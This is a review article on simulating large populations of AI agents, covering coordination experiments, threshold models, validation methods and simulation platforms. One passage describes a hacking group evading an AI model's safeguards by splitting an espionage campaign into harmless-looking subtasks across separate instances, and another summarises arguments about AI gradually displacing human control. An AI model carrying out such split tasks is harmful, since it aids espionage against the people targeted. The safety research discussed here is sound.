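# Simulating large populations of AI agents: methods, findings and validation

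## What is simulated, and why

In multi-agent simulation, researchers run many interacting agents on a computer and record what the group does. Economists and sociologists have used this method since around 1970, with agents that follow a few written rules. In the last few years, researchers have also used AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions in an environment over several steps and are now usually built on a language model. Researchers look for results that no single agent exhibits, such as a convention that everyone adopts, a shared resource that runs out, or a gradual shift of decisions from people to machines.

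A small experiment from the University of Tokyo illustrates why groups of agents need to be studied as well as individual agents. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one computing job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, and could now process six jobs per round. Server B could process two. The status report lagged by two rounds and still listed A as down. In one test, nine agents had unfinished jobs and one round left before the deadline, and each received a record showing that A had just completed a request. In all 24 runs with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A, so six jobs finished, three missed the deadline, and B went unused.

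None of the nine misread the evidence. A was working, and it was the larger server. Someone who tested a single agent on the same two servers would see it choose A, see the job finish, and record a success. The loss appears only in the sum. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2),

so seven requests to A and two to B complete eight jobs, while nine to A complete six. Each agent would even have gained by switching: with the other eight at A, its chance of success was 6/9 at A and certain at B. But the agents could not see one another's choices, and all nine had the same prompt. Telling the Haiku agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing.

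Another test by Ezaki and colleagues shows that more single-agent testing would not have closed the gap. They drew 24 random numbers and added one to each prompt, with no instruction about its use. In one arrangement, all nine members of a group got the same number, and in the other, all nine got different numbers. Both arrangements contained the same 216 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose A nearly as often in both (160 and 158 times). Yet groups with a common number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. A tester who tried every prompt on one agent at a time would have the same data for both arrangements, and could not tell which was better without knowing which agents shared a group.

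When six jobs were waiting instead of nine, the Haiku agents again all chose A, but their unanimity did no harm. In the nine-job test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the opposite problem and sent most requests to the small server.

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues argue that individually aligned agents can produce collectively unsafe outcomes when they share finite resources. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which five agents each request between 2 and 8 teraflops of computing power from a pool of 20. A request for 5 looks modest, but five such requests exceed the pool, and a throttling rule then cuts everyone's share. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over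 to the group. In one of his cases, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Developers do little testing of groups. In August 2026 Anderson could find only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in system cards (the documents that developers publish with a new model): some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and a competitive business simulation called Vending Bench Arena.

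### Terms and a short history

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the loop of acting and observing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. Putting the same model in a different harness produces, for practical purposes, a different agent.

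An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals follow rules and interact. Researchers use it to measure population-level outcomes, which are quantities defined for the whole population, such as a price, a shared norm or the share of decisions made by humans. In the Tokyo experiment, each agent chooses a server, and the number of completed jobs is a population-level outcome.

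The economist Thomas Schelling built the best-known early example, a model of residential segregation, around 1970. His households had only a mild preference for neighbours of their own kind and moved when they had too few, but strongly segregated neighbourhoods still formed. In the 1990s Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell went much further with Sugarscape, a simulated landscape where agents move about and gather sugar. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how group formation, cultural transmission and conflict emerged in Sugarscape from local rules, without central control. Epstein later argued that social scientists have not explained how a phenomenon emerges unless they have grown it in a simulation.

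In such models the researcher writes every rule, so each individual is easy to understand and only the population's behaviour is hard to explain. Agents that run on language models can act without such rules. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents into a small simulated town, each with a one-paragraph description of its occupation and relationships. They then gave one agent the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the agents passed on invitations, asked one another to the party as dates, and turned up together at the right time. In a conventional video game, programmers would have had to script all this for each character. But researchers can't read the rules of these agents' behaviour from the code. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, expects such simulations to be doubly hard to explain, because the individual is now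 as opaque as the population.

### Two uses of simulation

In a human-surrogate simulation, AI agents stand in for people so that researchers can study what people would do. Park and colleagues, who wanted "believable proxies of human behavior", built this kind of simulation. In an AI-population simulation, the agents represent AI agents that companies have deployed or will deploy. The two kinds can look identical on screen, and some experiments serve both purposes, but they fail in different ways. For example, the agents in Park's simulated town repeatedly spoke too formally, a habit that came from the language model. That is a defect in an agent standing in for a shopkeeper, but it would be a finding in a study of how deployed assistants talk to each other.

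Simulating populations of AI agents to study the agents themselves is newer than using them to study people. In early 2025 Swarup observed that modellers were using language models to represent human behaviour but not the behaviour of language models, and he proposed simulations that would mix ordinary people, people with AI tools and autonomous AI agents. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, consider AI assistants that act for users and together produce poor results. They ask a model to write a strategy and then translate it into code, so that they can inspect the strategy before deployment and run it in populations of hundreds. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies language models as devices that compete for a limited resource, such as charging slots or radio bandwidth, and states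 that he is not using them to simulate humans.

Researchers who simulate AI agents to study the agents themselves can use the same model that a company deploys, as Ezaki and colleagues did with commercial models. Earlier modellers did not have this advantage; Schelling, for example, could not put real households on his board. Using the deployed model largely removes the question of whether the agent resembles its original, but doubts remain about other parts of the simulation.

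Johnson's agents run on seven copies of small, old language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. He argues that his experiment is more than a proxy for real devices, because a car or a medical device can run models of this size locally. He may be right about the size, but the language model in his set-up only predicts the next number in a series of past demand figures. Johnson's own code turns the prediction into a decision, adjusts each agent's disposition after wins and losses, and sorts the agents into what he calls tribes. A manufacturer would put different code around the model, and that change in environment could change the results.

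Incentives raise a similar problem. Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to complete its own job and did not test a shared objective, which a company running all nine agents might well give them.

*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that toy experiments with current language models cannot give robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The paper recommends studying specific properties of agents instead of replaying standard games. The objection is serious for predictions about future systems but weaker against claims about systems now on sale. Some of the properties it recommends studying appear only in relation to other agents, so finding them will take multi-agent experiments anyway. Even results for current models can vary between repetitions. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated one condition with identical prompts during October 2026, the share of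 GPT-6 Luna agents choosing server A without the success record ranged from 27 to 52 percent.

### Reasons given for the work

Raymond Douglas co-authored the paper that set out the argument for gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps. *Gradual disempowerment* (Douglas, 2025), his list of follow-up projects on the forum LessWrong, includes an entry titled "Simulating entire civilizations". His reasons are that researchers can now run hundreds of interacting agents to learn about how people interact, and that the dynamics among AI systems are likely to matter in their own right. He is particularly interested in culture, specifically how far ideas spread across groups of AIs and which ideas survive as they spread. He also wants to know how good groups of AIs are at getting out of a bad equilibrium,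 a state that is poor for everyone but that nobody can improve by acting alone.

Douglas thinks an empirical understanding of how civilizations develop is nearly a precondition for a good outcome after human-level AI. Hundreds of agents are far from a civilization, and he presents the entry as a direction more than a design. He suspects that much of the useful work is finding out which experiments are worth doing and building tools that make them easy to run. In another entry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, he objects that many existing models take property rights and similar foundations of society as given, when whether those foundations will hold is part of the question. A simulated economy whose code enforces ownership perfectly cannot be used to test whether ownership would erode.

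Soto (2024) had made a fuller argument a year earlier in *The need for multi-agent experiments*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He calls for experiments that approximate the deployment of many AIs across a whole society. He argues that AI could reduce human control in two steps. Developers introduce agents with certain properties into certain positions, and the agents then interact with each other and with everything else. Alignment research has mostly studied the properties, and Soto wants people to study the interactions too.

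Soto acknowledges that his case depends on three conditions. The first is that no single AI system quickly outgrows all others; if one did, its own properties would decide the outcome and interaction would hardly matter. The second is that developers can align individual agents reasonably well, since otherwise the trouble starts earlier. The third is that sufficiently intelligent agents do not solve their coordination problems unaided. Soto estimates a 65 percent chance that capable AIs, each aligned with its own principal, would not automatically avoid catastrophic conflict. Most sceptics probably disagree with him about the first condition, which no simulation of the kind he proposes could settle.

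Soto argues that theory alone is not enough because some dynamics appear only at scale and in detailed settings, and simple models leave them out. If some feature of a society tends to concentrate power, a mathematician might prove it without running a simulation. But experiments can suggest what would be worth proving, and can show behaviour for which no tractable theory exists. Soto cites the long military use of wargames and the use of agent-based models to study viruses.

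The two-server case suggests that this answer is right for a single simultaneous choice, where measured response rates and a formula predict the outcome very well. If nine agents choose independently and each picks A with probability p, the expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40, when p is about 0.74. The value of p had to be measured, and it was 1 for Haiku and about a third for Gemini. Ezaki and colleagues estimated such probabilities from some batches and used them to predict the average number of completed jobs in the others. The mean error was 0.056 jobs in the conditions where choices varied. However, the formula is itself a small model of the population, and it assumes that agents don't react to one another. When agents talk, imitate and retaliate over many rounds, there is usually no such formula.

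Soto also claims that adding realistic detail will, on average, bring a simulation closer to the real system. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the modeller can get each added detail wrong. Soto himself concedes that limited computing power lets researchers try only a sparse sample of starting conditions, that extrapolating from short laboratory runs to the long course of real events may remain partly untestable, and that the work may shift probability estimates modestly more often than it produces new insights.

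### What a simulation can deliver

How much these limits matter depends on the simulation's purpose. A researcher may want to show that an outcome is possible, explain it, compare policies or make a forecast, and each of these needs stronger evidence than the one before.

A single run can show that an outcome is possible, provided that nobody wrote the outcome into the rules. Haiku's idle server proves that well-informed agents can waste capacity, even if no data centre ever worked that way.

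To explain the outcome, a researcher must also find out which features of the set-up produce it. Epstein's standard is too weak for this, because quite different rules can produce the same pattern. Pierucci and colleagues propose changing one condition at a time, such as what agents can see, the order in which they act or how much they remember, and checking whether the pattern persists. Handing out the same prompts in different groupings was an experiment of this type. It gives good evidence that shared inputs were a cause of the lost jobs in GPT-6.1 Sol, but it does not show that shared inputs are the cause whenever real services overload.

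Researchers who compare policies need evidence that the ranking will hold where the policies will be applied. Ezaki and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which each agent received a random number between 0 and 1, and those with a number below 0.22 had to use server B while the rest chose freely. Completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.33 in groups of Haiku agents but fell from 6.25 to 5.25 in groups of GPT-6 Luna agents, because many of the Luna agents that were free to choose also went to B. An operator who tested the rule on Haiku and then applied it to Luna would have reduced the number of completed jobs. Swarup adds that researchers usually test only the interventions they already had in mind, so the best policy in a comparison may only be the best that anyone thought of.

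Forecasting is the most demanding use of a simulation. It requires the right mechanism and the right inputs: which models people will deploy, in what numbers, with what instructions and under what rules. The forecaster also needs a record of success against data not used to build the simulation. Pierucci and colleagues compare their model with field data as the last stage of their method, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model is incomplete or badly fitted, or that something else has distorted the observations. Some populations may be impossible to predict. Swarup gives the example of the stock market, where traders exploit any regularity they find until prices adjust and the regularity disappears.

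## From rules for individuals to results for a population

Rule-based models are small enough to analyze completely. In a well-known example, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd that may or may not riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Someone with threshold 0 will riot alone, while someone with threshold 80 waits until 80 others are rioting. Granovetter meant the model to apply to any choice between two options whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others choose the same way, and his examples included strikes, voting, migration and the adoption of birth control.

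### The parts of a model

To simulate this crowd, a programmer gives each agent a state, which consists of a fixed threshold and a record of whether the person has joined. The decision rule is to join once the number of rioters has reached the threshold. The programmer also chooses who observes whom and the order in which agents update. In the basic version, everybody sees the whole crowd. Granovetter's people all decide at once, using the count from the previous round, but they could also decide one after another. Chance enters only when the program draws the thresholds, because the decision rule is deterministic. The population-level outcome is the number of rioters once nobody else wants to join.

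```
for each setting of the parameters:
    for each replicate:
        set the random seed
        draw a threshold for each person; nobody has joined yet
        repeat until the number of rioters stops changing:
            level = number of people who have joined
            for each person:
                if level >= this person's threshold, the person joins
            record the new number of rioters
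```

A replicate is one of several runs of a simulation that use the same settings but different random seeds. The seed is the starting number from which the computer generates its random draws, so the same seed reproduces the same run exactly. In a population of language-model agents, a call to the model replaces the one-line rule and usually adds its own randomness.

### Two nearly identical crowds

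Suppose 100 people have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. In the first round, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One person is now rioting, so the person with threshold 1 joins. Then the person with threshold 2 joins, and after 100 rounds the whole crowd is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would be willing to join a riot of one, so the riot would end with a single rioter.

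The average threshold in the second crowd is 49.51 instead of 49.50. Whose threshold changes matters more than the size of the change: raising the threshold of 50 to 51 would have stopped the riot at 50 people, while raising the 99 to 100 would have kept only the last person from joining. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds are almost the same. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) add an extreme case in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. If every member of a group has a threshold of 1, everyone is eager to act but no one will start. Their average threshold is far below that of Granovetter's first crowd, where everyone riots.

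Predicting what a population will do from the average traits of its members is therefore risky, and so is inferring their traits from what the population did. Granovetter found a similar jump in crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve, so the effect is not limited to this example, which looks contrived because it depends on a chain in which every link is exactly one person.

### Replacing the crowd with an equation

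Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, with thresholds now expressed as percentages of the crowd, and let r(t) be the share rioting after round t. The people rioting in the next round are exactly those whose thresholds the current riot has reached, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this equation to normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 12, the riot settles at about 4 percent of the crowd. With 13, it grows from 2.7 percent after the first round to 9.6 percent after the sixth and 44.7 percent after the tenth, and by the twelfth practically everyone is rioting. The change from a small riot to a nearly universal one occurs at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Granovetter could explain this mathematically, but he saw no obvious sociological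 reason why such a slight change should have so large an effect.

The equation is a mean-field approximation, which replaces each individual's separate interactions with the population average and so reduces a simulation to a few equations. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, a study of simple games played on a grid, explains that such a description neglects all spatial correlations and corresponds to a well-mixed population. In Granovetter's basic model everybody reacts to the same total, so the equation is exact as long as F describes the thresholds of the people actually present. It becomes inaccurate when F describes a larger population from which the crowd was drawn, when people react more to their neighbours than to the total, or when their decisions contain noise that F leaves out.

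The equation can be misleading simply because a crowd is small. Granovetter imagined a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. With the city's F, the equation predicts that everyone riots. But the chance that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of 0 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent, and another 14 percent of crowds contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. About half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none. Two cities with identical populations could have very different histories of rioting just because of who happened to gather.

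Social networks make it harder to get from individual rules to population results because people see only part of the population or give some of it more weight. In Granovetter's illustration, a person with a threshold of 50 percent stands in a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting. He would stay out if he weighted everyone equally, but he knows 20 of the people, 15 of them rioters, and counts each friend twice. He therefore counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Granovetter's co-workers then simulated many random friendship networks. The crowd that had stopped at one rioter remained fairly stable and rarely got beyond five or ten. In the crowd where everyone had rioted, the most common outcome became a single rioter under most of the settings they tried.

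In spatial models of cooperation, the outcome can depend on whether players update their strategies at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a well-mixed population where successful strategies spread, defectors take over. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put players without memory on a grid, where cooperators can cluster together, and cooperation survived. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that the players all changed strategy at the same moment, which is artificial, and showed simulations in which cooperation died out once players updated at different times. Defenders of the original result answered that it also holds in continuous time, over a wide range of parameters. Macy and Evtushenko tried both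 kinds of updating in the riot model and got nearly identical results. Modelers therefore have to check the effect of update timing in each model.

Noise in individual decisions has a surprising effect. Macy and Evtushenko let people make mistakes, so that a person joins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already rioting, and m sets how sharp the decision is. They also allowed rioters to leave. With m = 0.2, people deviate from the strict rule about 3 percent of the time on average. Macy and Evtushenko applied this to groups of 100 with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, right at Granovetter's critical point. Without noise, about a quarter of the groups rioted almost completely and the rest stalled. With noise, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds. Individuals had become less predictable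 and the groups more so.

The mean-field equation helps explain this. Deciding with such errors is equivalent to adding a fresh random amount to everyone's threshold in each round. For m = 0.2, that amount has a standard deviation of about 9.1, which raises the total spread from 12.2 to √(12.2² + 9.1²), or about 15. This is well above the level at which the riot takes off. The original equation fails because it omits the noise, and adding it gives the right result for large groups but not for small ones. In groups of ten, Macy and Evtushenko found that outcomes were nearly as unpredictable with noise as without, because ten people make too few mistakes to bridge the gaps between their thresholds. In their tests, noise never stopped a riot that would otherwise have succeeded, but this depends on the model. In some models of delegation, noise can cause a population to lose a skill.

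### Replicates, sweeps and critical thresholds

At the critical point without noise, participation averaged 25 percent across Macy and Evtushenko's 100 groups. Hardly any group was near that average, since most stalled early and the others reached nearly full participation. Researchers who report only an average over replicates can thus describe an outcome that almost never occurs. Running only a few replicates can also mislead. If a quarter of groups riot, there is a 24 percent chance that five replicates will include no large riot. Even with 100 replicates, the average in this case is uncertain by about four percentage points, because groups differ so much.

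Replicates account for chance, but every run in a batch uses the same parameter values. In a parameter sweep, researchers repeat the batch over a range of values. Macy and Evtushenko varied the mean and standard deviation of the thresholds, each from 0 to about 100, and drew 100 groups at every combination. On their map of the results, riots fail in one region and succeed in another, and in a thin band between the two the outcome depends on exactly who is in the group.

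Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the result depends on each input. The simplest method is to change one input and hold the rest fixed, but this can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. For example, widening the spread of thresholds produces a sudden jump in participation when the mean threshold is 25. When the mean is 50, participation in the equation rises to half the crowd without a jump, so a researcher who varied the spread only at that mean would conclude that the model has no sudden riots.

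The rules need to be tested in the same way as the numbers. Macy and Evtushenko had made decisions both noisy and gradual, and either change might have produced the new result. So they ran a version in which people had a sharp threshold but did the wrong thing 3 percent of the time. The groups still overcame the gaps, which suggests that the mistakes were the cause.

A critical threshold is a parameter value near which a small change produces a large change in the outcome. Researchers usually locate one by starting with a coarse sweep, then taking finer steps where the outcome changes fastest. The spread between replicates also helps locate the threshold, because it is widest where some runs take off and others stall. Repeating the sweep with larger populations shows whether the change becomes sharper, as it should at a real threshold, or was only an effect of small groups. A mean-field equation,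 where one exists, can give the value directly. In Granovetter's model, the jump occurs where the curve F(r) just touches the line F(r) = r, at about 6 percent participation and a standard deviation of 12.2.

That figure is specific to one version of the model. Adding Macy and Evtushenko's noise lowers the critical standard deviation to roughly 8, by the same calculation. If a threshold persists under such changes, a modeller can report with some confidence that it exists. Its exact value is much less likely to apply to a real population, where nobody knows the noise or the network precisely.

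### Growing an outcome and explaining it

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, demanded that social scientists grow a pattern from simple local rules before claiming to explain it. He was mainly opposing arguments that an outcome is an equilibrium, a state that would persist if a population were in it. Such an argument doesn't show that the population would ever reach that state. In the riot model with a standard deviation of 12, for example, a riot of nearly everyone and a riot of 4 percent are both equilibria, but a crowd that starts out peaceful always ends at 4 percent. The simulation shows this in a few rounds, while a list of the equilibria would not show which one to expect.

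Epstein argues that a set of rules must generate an outcome to explain it, but that generating it is not enough, because different rules can do so equally well. He mentions a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing picture of a fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, although no real fern grows in that order. He therefore treats rules that generate a pattern as only a candidate explanation. If there are several candidates, he says researchers must find out which is most plausible for real individuals, perhaps in a psychology laboratory.

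Each run is strictly a deduction, because its outcome follows from the rules, the starting conditions and the random seed. Epstein points out that this holds even for models that include chance, because the computer generates its random numbers by a fixed procedure. A run therefore proves that its assumptions are sufficient to produce the outcome, but not that they were at work in the world, since other assumptions could produce the same outcome.

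Suppose observers count 100 rioters in a square. A crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 would produce that number, and so would a crowd with a bell curve of thresholds and a little noise, or one whose members ignore each other and all react to the same announcement. Observers could not tell these explanations apart from the total, but they could from the timing. The first crowd grows by one person per round, the second grows slowly and then very fast, and the third riots all at once. Removing likely instigators might work on the first crowd but would do little to the third.

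*Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) proposes a systematic way to search for rival explanations. The modeller specifies the outcome and a set of building blocks for rules, and a program evolves agents that produce the outcome. This could reveal explanations the modeller would never have thought of. It also makes it clearer that several explanations can produce the same outcome, and choosing between them still requires further evidence.

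A simulation that fails to match history can be more informative than one that succeeds. Epstein and several archaeologists simulated the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until about 1300. They reconstructed rainfall, water and potential harvests for each hectare and year from 800 to 1300, placed artificial households where the real ones had lived, and gave them rules for choosing farmland and homes. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and crashed around 1300, but it did not disappear. Epstein thinks the valley could still have supported people, so social or cultural reasons probably contributed to the Anasazi's departure. That is plausible, but the simulation also overestimated the population in general, and an error in the farming rules could also explain why some simulated households remained.

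### Matching several patterns at once

The Anasazi project could compare more than a single total, including the timing of booms and declines, the location of settlements and the final disappearance. Ecologists have developed this kind of comparison into a general method. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presented it as a strategy for designing, testing and analysing bottom-up models. Researchers first identify several patterns in the real system that bear on their question. They then build a model with the entities and variables those patterns need to appear, try alternative rules for individual behaviour, and discard rules that fail to reproduce the patterns. Quantitative patterns can also narrow down the parameter values.

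Using several patterns makes it less likely that a wrong model will pass by luck. If such a model has a one-in-five chance of matching any given pattern, it has a one-in-125 chance of matching three unrelated ones. Even rough patterns can therefore be a strict test when one model must produce all of them with the same settings. This calculation assumes that the patterns are independent. The final size of a riot and the number of windows broken would probably rise and fall together, so matching both is little more evidence than matching one.

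This is a good but incomplete answer to the objection that many rules fit one outcome, because two models may still match every pattern on the list. Once researchers have used patterns to choose rules or parameters, those patterns are calibration data and can't also be used for validation, which requires data that played no part in building the model. The method also needs a real system to observe. Without one, the patterns are often just general beliefs about how the system and its agents should behave, and matching them shows only that the model agrees with those beliefs.

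### Describing a model so that others can rebuild it

To find a mistake in the program or an arbitrary choice that happens to drive the result, someone else has to rebuild the model from its description, because running the same program with new seeds will not reveal either. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, did this with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how social norms evolve as successful strategies multiply over generations. They could get the opposite of Axelrod's results by running the model for longer, slightly changing some parameters, or replacing some arbitrary assumptions.

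To make such checks easier, ecologists introduced a standard format in 2006 called ODD, which stands for Overview, Design concepts, Details. In its current version, set out by Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, a description has seven parts, always in the same order. For the riot model they could look like this:

| Part of the description | Content for the riot model |
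|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | Test whether the spread of thresholds can explain why similar crowds end differently |
| Entities, state variables and scales | 100 people, each with a threshold and a record of having joined; time in rounds; no geography |
| Process overview and scheduling | All people compare the last count with their thresholds, then all update together |
| Design concepts | Riot size emerges from individual decisions; everyone sees the whole crowd; chance affects only the thresholds |
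| Initialization | Nobody has joined; thresholds come from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 12.2 |
| Input data | None |
| Submodels | The exact joining rule, whether rioters can leave, and the treatment of thresholds below 0 or above 100 |

The fourth part covers eleven concepts. The most important, according to Grimm, Railsback and their co-authors, distinguishes the key processes the modeller has imposed from those that arise from the agents' own decisions. Readers need this distinction to judge whether a surprising outcome emerged from the interactions or was already in the rules.

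ODD descriptions typically take five to ten pages, and those of complex models can exceed 30, so they often end up in supplements that reviewers read less carefully. Modellers also tend to describe the model they have in mind instead of the one they programmed, and then leave out details that others need. Grimm and colleagues suggest the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does", and recommend pointing readers to the relevant parts of the code. By early 2019 ecologists were using ODD widely, but the share of agent-based modelling papers using it had grown significantly only in the life sciences.

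## How populations of language-model agents are built

Language-model agents replace the riot model's one-line rule with a longer procedure. The program collects information for the agent, writes a prompt, sends it to the model and translates the reply into a form the simulation can process. Researchers make choices at every stage, and many of those choices can change what the population does.

### One household in one time step

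*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation platform that runs every time step in the same order. One of its studies is a modern version of Schelling's segregation model, with households in 781 Chicago census tracts (small statistical districts). At each step, a household decides whether to stay or move to another tract.

The step begins with outside events. In one example, the program adds two transit stations to a tract, broadcasts a citywide news item and sends a notice to one district. Researchers also introduce their experimental interventions at this point.

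The program then assembles what each household observes. A household in another part of the city gets the news item but not the district notice. In many simulations, agents also observe what their contacts think, so the researcher has to choose a social network. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this choice by placing the same 1,000 agents in six networks for 20 simulated days. In the three sparse networks, between 33 and 39 percent of agents were sceptical of the proposition at the end, about the same as at the start. In the three dense networks, one of them taken from real friendships on the streaming site Twitch, the share rose to between 49 and 64 percent.

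Next comes memory, which the program has to supply because a language model retains nothing between calls. By default, SocioVerse2 gives each agent a list of its own last eight actions. Park's simulated town used a more elaborate method. The program stored every observation and ranked the stored memories by

score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each term scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency decays with every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The language model itself rates importance when the memory forms, and relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The highest-ranked memories go into the prompt. Now and then the program also asks the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, and stores those as new memories. An agent with an eight-step window can't hold a grudge for nine steps, while an agent with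 ranked memories can, so the choice could decide the result of a study about retaliation or reputation.

The prompt combines the household's profile, its observations and its memories. The language of the prompt can also affect the results. Guan and colleagues generated conversations about whether short videos reduce attention spans, and listeners changed their opinion in 30 percent of the Chinese conversations but only 25 percent of the French ones. When they simulated whole populations using the two sets of conversations, opinions developed differently. For conversations about a future city on Mars, the rates differed by less than one percentage point between the two languages.

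The model's reply must name an action from a fixed list. In the Chicago example, a household chooses "move", names a destination and gives its reason as "safety offsets low own-group share". The model generates this reason too, and it may not be what led to the choice. The list also limits what the population can do, so households that can only stay or move will never organise a protest or share a flat. SocioVerse2 also labels each decision as coming from a language model, a fixed rule, a fallback or the replay of an earlier run. These labels are useful because, in a run with many fallbacks, the programmer's default would determine much of the population's behaviour.

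Finally, the program applies the actions to the environment. In the example, 93 households tried to move and 37 did. Ordinary code, not the language model, kept the other 56 where they were. The program then recalculates the racial composition of the affected tracts, which households observe in the next step.

SocioVerse2 applies all actions together at the end of a round, so every household decides using the same information. Guan's platform, Light Society, queues events by time and priority, and processes them together only if both match. The dispute over cooperation on a grid showed that such differences in timing can reverse a result.

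Because the program records every action, researchers can also replay a simulation up to a chosen step and then change one thing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an eight-step opinion simulation, split after step 4 into one branch with a media campaign and one without. They attribute any later difference between the branches to the campaign alone. That claim is too strong if the model's replies are random, because two branches without a campaign would also diverge. Researchers therefore need several replicates of each branch, although the shared history removes one source of noise.

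### What the main platforms offer

The platforms differ enormously in size, and the largest ones generally give each agent the least to do.

| Platform | Number of agents | Environment | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents (2023) | 25 | A small town | Plan its day, move around, talk, remember and draw conclusions |
| Concordia (2023) | Usually small groups | A situation described in words | Attempt anything it can put into words |
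| Project Sid (2024) | Up to about 1,000 | The video game Minecraft | Move, gather materials, talk and trade |
| OASIS (2024) | Up to 1 million | An imitation of a social media site | Post, comment, like and follow |
| AgentTorch (2024) | 8.4 million | New York City during an epidemic | Decide whether to isolate or go to work |
| AgentSociety (2025) | About 10,000 | A city with realistic infrastructure | Travel, work, spend money and talk |
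| Light Society (2025) | 1 billion | A social network | Agree, disagree or stay neutral on a statement |
| SocioVerse2 (2026) | Up to 250,000 households | Depends on the study | Choose from a list of actions set for the study |
| APS (2026) | 10 million | A social network during an emergency | Choose one of five options per round |

Concordia, developed at Google DeepMind, is unusual in having no fixed list of actions. A language model acts as a game master, as in a tabletop role-playing game, and determines what happens when an agent tries something. This gives agents a lot of freedom, but the results also depend on the game master's outputs.

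The table counts agents, not separate decisions by a language model. OASIS, for example, activates only some of its agents in each time step. *GenWorld* (2026), a paper on a city-simulation platform, criticises an earlier platform, MobileCity, for gaining speed at large scale partly by switching off its language-model components.

A population can have far more agents than the number of different individuals it is based on. Guan and colleagues built their profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, by turning each respondent's answers into a description beginning "You are". Their billion agents share 10,000 profiles, so each profile occurs about 100,000 times. *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fills a population of 10 million with slightly altered copies of about 90,000 respondents to the same survey.

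SocioVerse2 draws on a larger collection of about 10.4 million searchable profiles, most of them derived from users of X and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. It can reweight them until the simulated population matches census figures for characteristics such as age and income. Where no real profile fits, it generates one and labels it as artificial. Simulating a population of AI agents rather than people would need data on the agents' models, instructions, tools and permissions, and on the people or companies they work for, but nobody publishes a census of these.

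### Reaching larger numbers

If every agent calls the model once per round, simulating N agents for T rounds takes N × T calls. APS has 10 million agents and eight rounds, which would take 80 million calls at that rate, but Zheng and colleagues needed only 209,900.

One simulation of a chemical attack on a subway, in which agents received new information each round, reduced its use of the language model by letting similar agents share answers. The program sorts agents into groups with similar profiles and queries the language model only for the decisions of a few members of each group, called prototypes. Every other member takes the most common answer among the prototypes closest to it, with closer ones counting for more.

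At the end, 54 percent of agents had the same answer as in a full simulation with 80 million calls. The overall shares of the five options matched more closely because individual errors partly cancelled out. Zheng and colleagues measured the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.094 for APS, and 0.191 and 0.264 for adapted versions of two earlier methods.

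The match was closer in smaller populations, at 0.021 for 100,000 agents. However, the large runs also used a different language model, because its provider offered it for free, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of population size.

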